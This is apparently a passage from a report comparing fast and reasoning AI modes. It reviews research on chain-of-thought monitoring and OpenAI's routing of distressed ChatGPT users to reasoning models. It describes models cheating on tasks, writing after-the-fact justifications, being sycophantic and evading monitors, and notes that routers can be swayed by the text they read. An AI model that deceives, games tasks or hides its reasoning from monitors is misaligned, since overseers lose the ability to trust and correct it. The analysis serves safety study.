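Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to look for misbehavior such as cheating on a task or lying about the result. A monitor can always read a model's actions and answers. If the model reasoned in words, the monitor can also read its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much the chain of thought helps, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

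- Researchers change something in the model's environment, and the monitor has to detect why the model's behavior changed.
- Experts list the few ways of solving a problem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- The monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. They also did better when the model had reasoned for longer. Fast mode leaves no chain of thought to read, so it removes the more useful evidence. However, these results come from reasoning models at different effort levels, so they do not directly measure a model that answers with no reasoning. OpenAI later added monitoring results to the system cards of o3 and the thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4,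 but its list includes no fast model.

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a no-thinking condition. The researchers added misleading cues to questions and tried eight ways of changing how much Qwen3-4B reasoned. When responses were longer, the model mentioned the cue more often (a correlation of 0.63), switched to the cue's wrong answer less often (−0.53) and went undetected by the monitor less often. If each of the eight methods supplies one data point, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the link between length and mentioning the cue could be chance. The methods also change more than length. This evidence agrees with OpenAI's but is weaker.

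A skeptic could reply that written reasoning does not always reveal what drove the answer, so losing it may do little harm. There is good evidence for the premise. Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed models' decisions by steering and found that the models often wrote reasons for the new decision. In OpenAI's evaluations, monitors did very badly on a sycophancy test, which measures whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

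Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored reasoning for legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored high on both. But a justification made up afterward could also score high, because neither score measures whether the model used the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

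The skeptic's conclusion goes too far, though. OpenAI found that monitors predicted behavior better with the chain of thought, even though it was sometimes incomplete or misleading. OpenAI also argues that training selects for reasoning that helps a model reach the right answer, so the text should contain much of the reasoning the model actually uses. This argument applies best to hard problems. A monitor loses nothing useful when a model answers 2 + 2 directly, but it loses more when an agent takes a consequential action without reasoning, as in the sample run where the agent emailed a birth certificate.

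Training for brevity could make monitoring harder even in slow mode. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the pressures that might reduce monitorability. It saw no material decline in two of its large reinforcement-learning runs, but other runs could still show one. AdaptThink's bonus for skipping reasoning and ACPO's length budget both apply this kind of pressure, and their tests measured accuracy and token use but not monitorability.

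OpenAI's results also suggest that a smaller model at higher effort can come close to the capability of a large model at low effort and be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the slightly lower capability or additional computing a "monitorability tax". The finding is based on one training run per model size and on tests of mathematics, science and programming. It does not account for the longer wait, which a fast mode is often meant to avoid.

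Asking the model about its answer afterward recovers some of the lost evidence. OpenAI kept the original reasoning in view and asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved monitoring, especially when the model had first answered at low effort. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying to the question. Monitors that saw only the reply gained less, so the replies did not disclose much. OpenAI suggests that follow-up questions might help even when the first answer involved no reasoning, but the model then has no earlier reasoning to consult. Follow-up questions also cannot prevent an action that an agent has already taken.

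### Routing distressed users

OpenAI also used ChatGPT's router for safety. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI explained that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better.

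By late September OpenAI was testing the system, and users who had chosen GPT-4o objected. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and made message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

The August scores support the plan only weakly. In difficult mental-health conversations, GPT-5's thinking model followed OpenAI's rules 46.6% of the time and the fast model 25.1%, so even perfect routing would have left more than half of these conversations with a bad response. OpenAI updated the fast model on October 3, and its score rose to 94.4%, a far larger gain than routing could have achieved. By this test, sending someone from the updated fast model to GPT-5's thinking model would have made a bad response more likely.

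In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), outside clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is somewhat uncertain, and they did not compare the updated model with a thinking model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the fast model's rate of made-up answers on a set of short factual questions rose slightly after the update, from 49% to 52%.

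When OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users that December, it also removed the safety routing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified this by saying that the new fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. The scores mostly support this. GPT-5.2 Instant reached 99.5% on mental health, ahead of GPT-5.2 Thinking at 91.5% and far ahead of the thinking model that was available when routing began. But it was slightly behind GPT-5.2 Thinking on self-harm (93.8% against 96.3%) and emotional reliance (93.8% against 95.5%), so routing conversations on those two topics to the thinking model might still have helped a little.

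A good default also protects people whose distress a router would miss. Distress is hard to detect because it is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a router caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, then out of a million messages it would flag 90 of the 100 with these signs and about 10,000 without them. Wrongly flagging only 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, but a router that strict would probably miss more people in distress. Each false alarm takes someone away from the model they chose, which GPT-4o users complained about.

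*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared models as safety and hallucination detectors with thinking on and off. Thinking made them more accurate overall, but it could reduce the share of problems they caught at strict settings that allow very few false alarms. The study did not test for distress, but if the result carries over, a distress detector might work better in fast mode, even when it hands the conversation to a model in slow mode.

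Any router can also be influenced by the text it reads, so it should not be the only safeguard.

Besides routing, OpenAI has tested its fast model in simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to the company's *GPT-5.5 Instant*. Such conversations are harder to judge one message at a time, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes updates meant to catch risk that builds up gradually.

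OpenAI's announcements of the safety routing do not report how many distressed users it missed, how many others it flagged by mistake, or whether the people it moved got better help. OpenAI's early measurements of real traffic have wide error bars because serious cases are rare. Without those figures, the published scores can show which model responds better to a difficult conversation, but not how much protection users lost when the routing ended.
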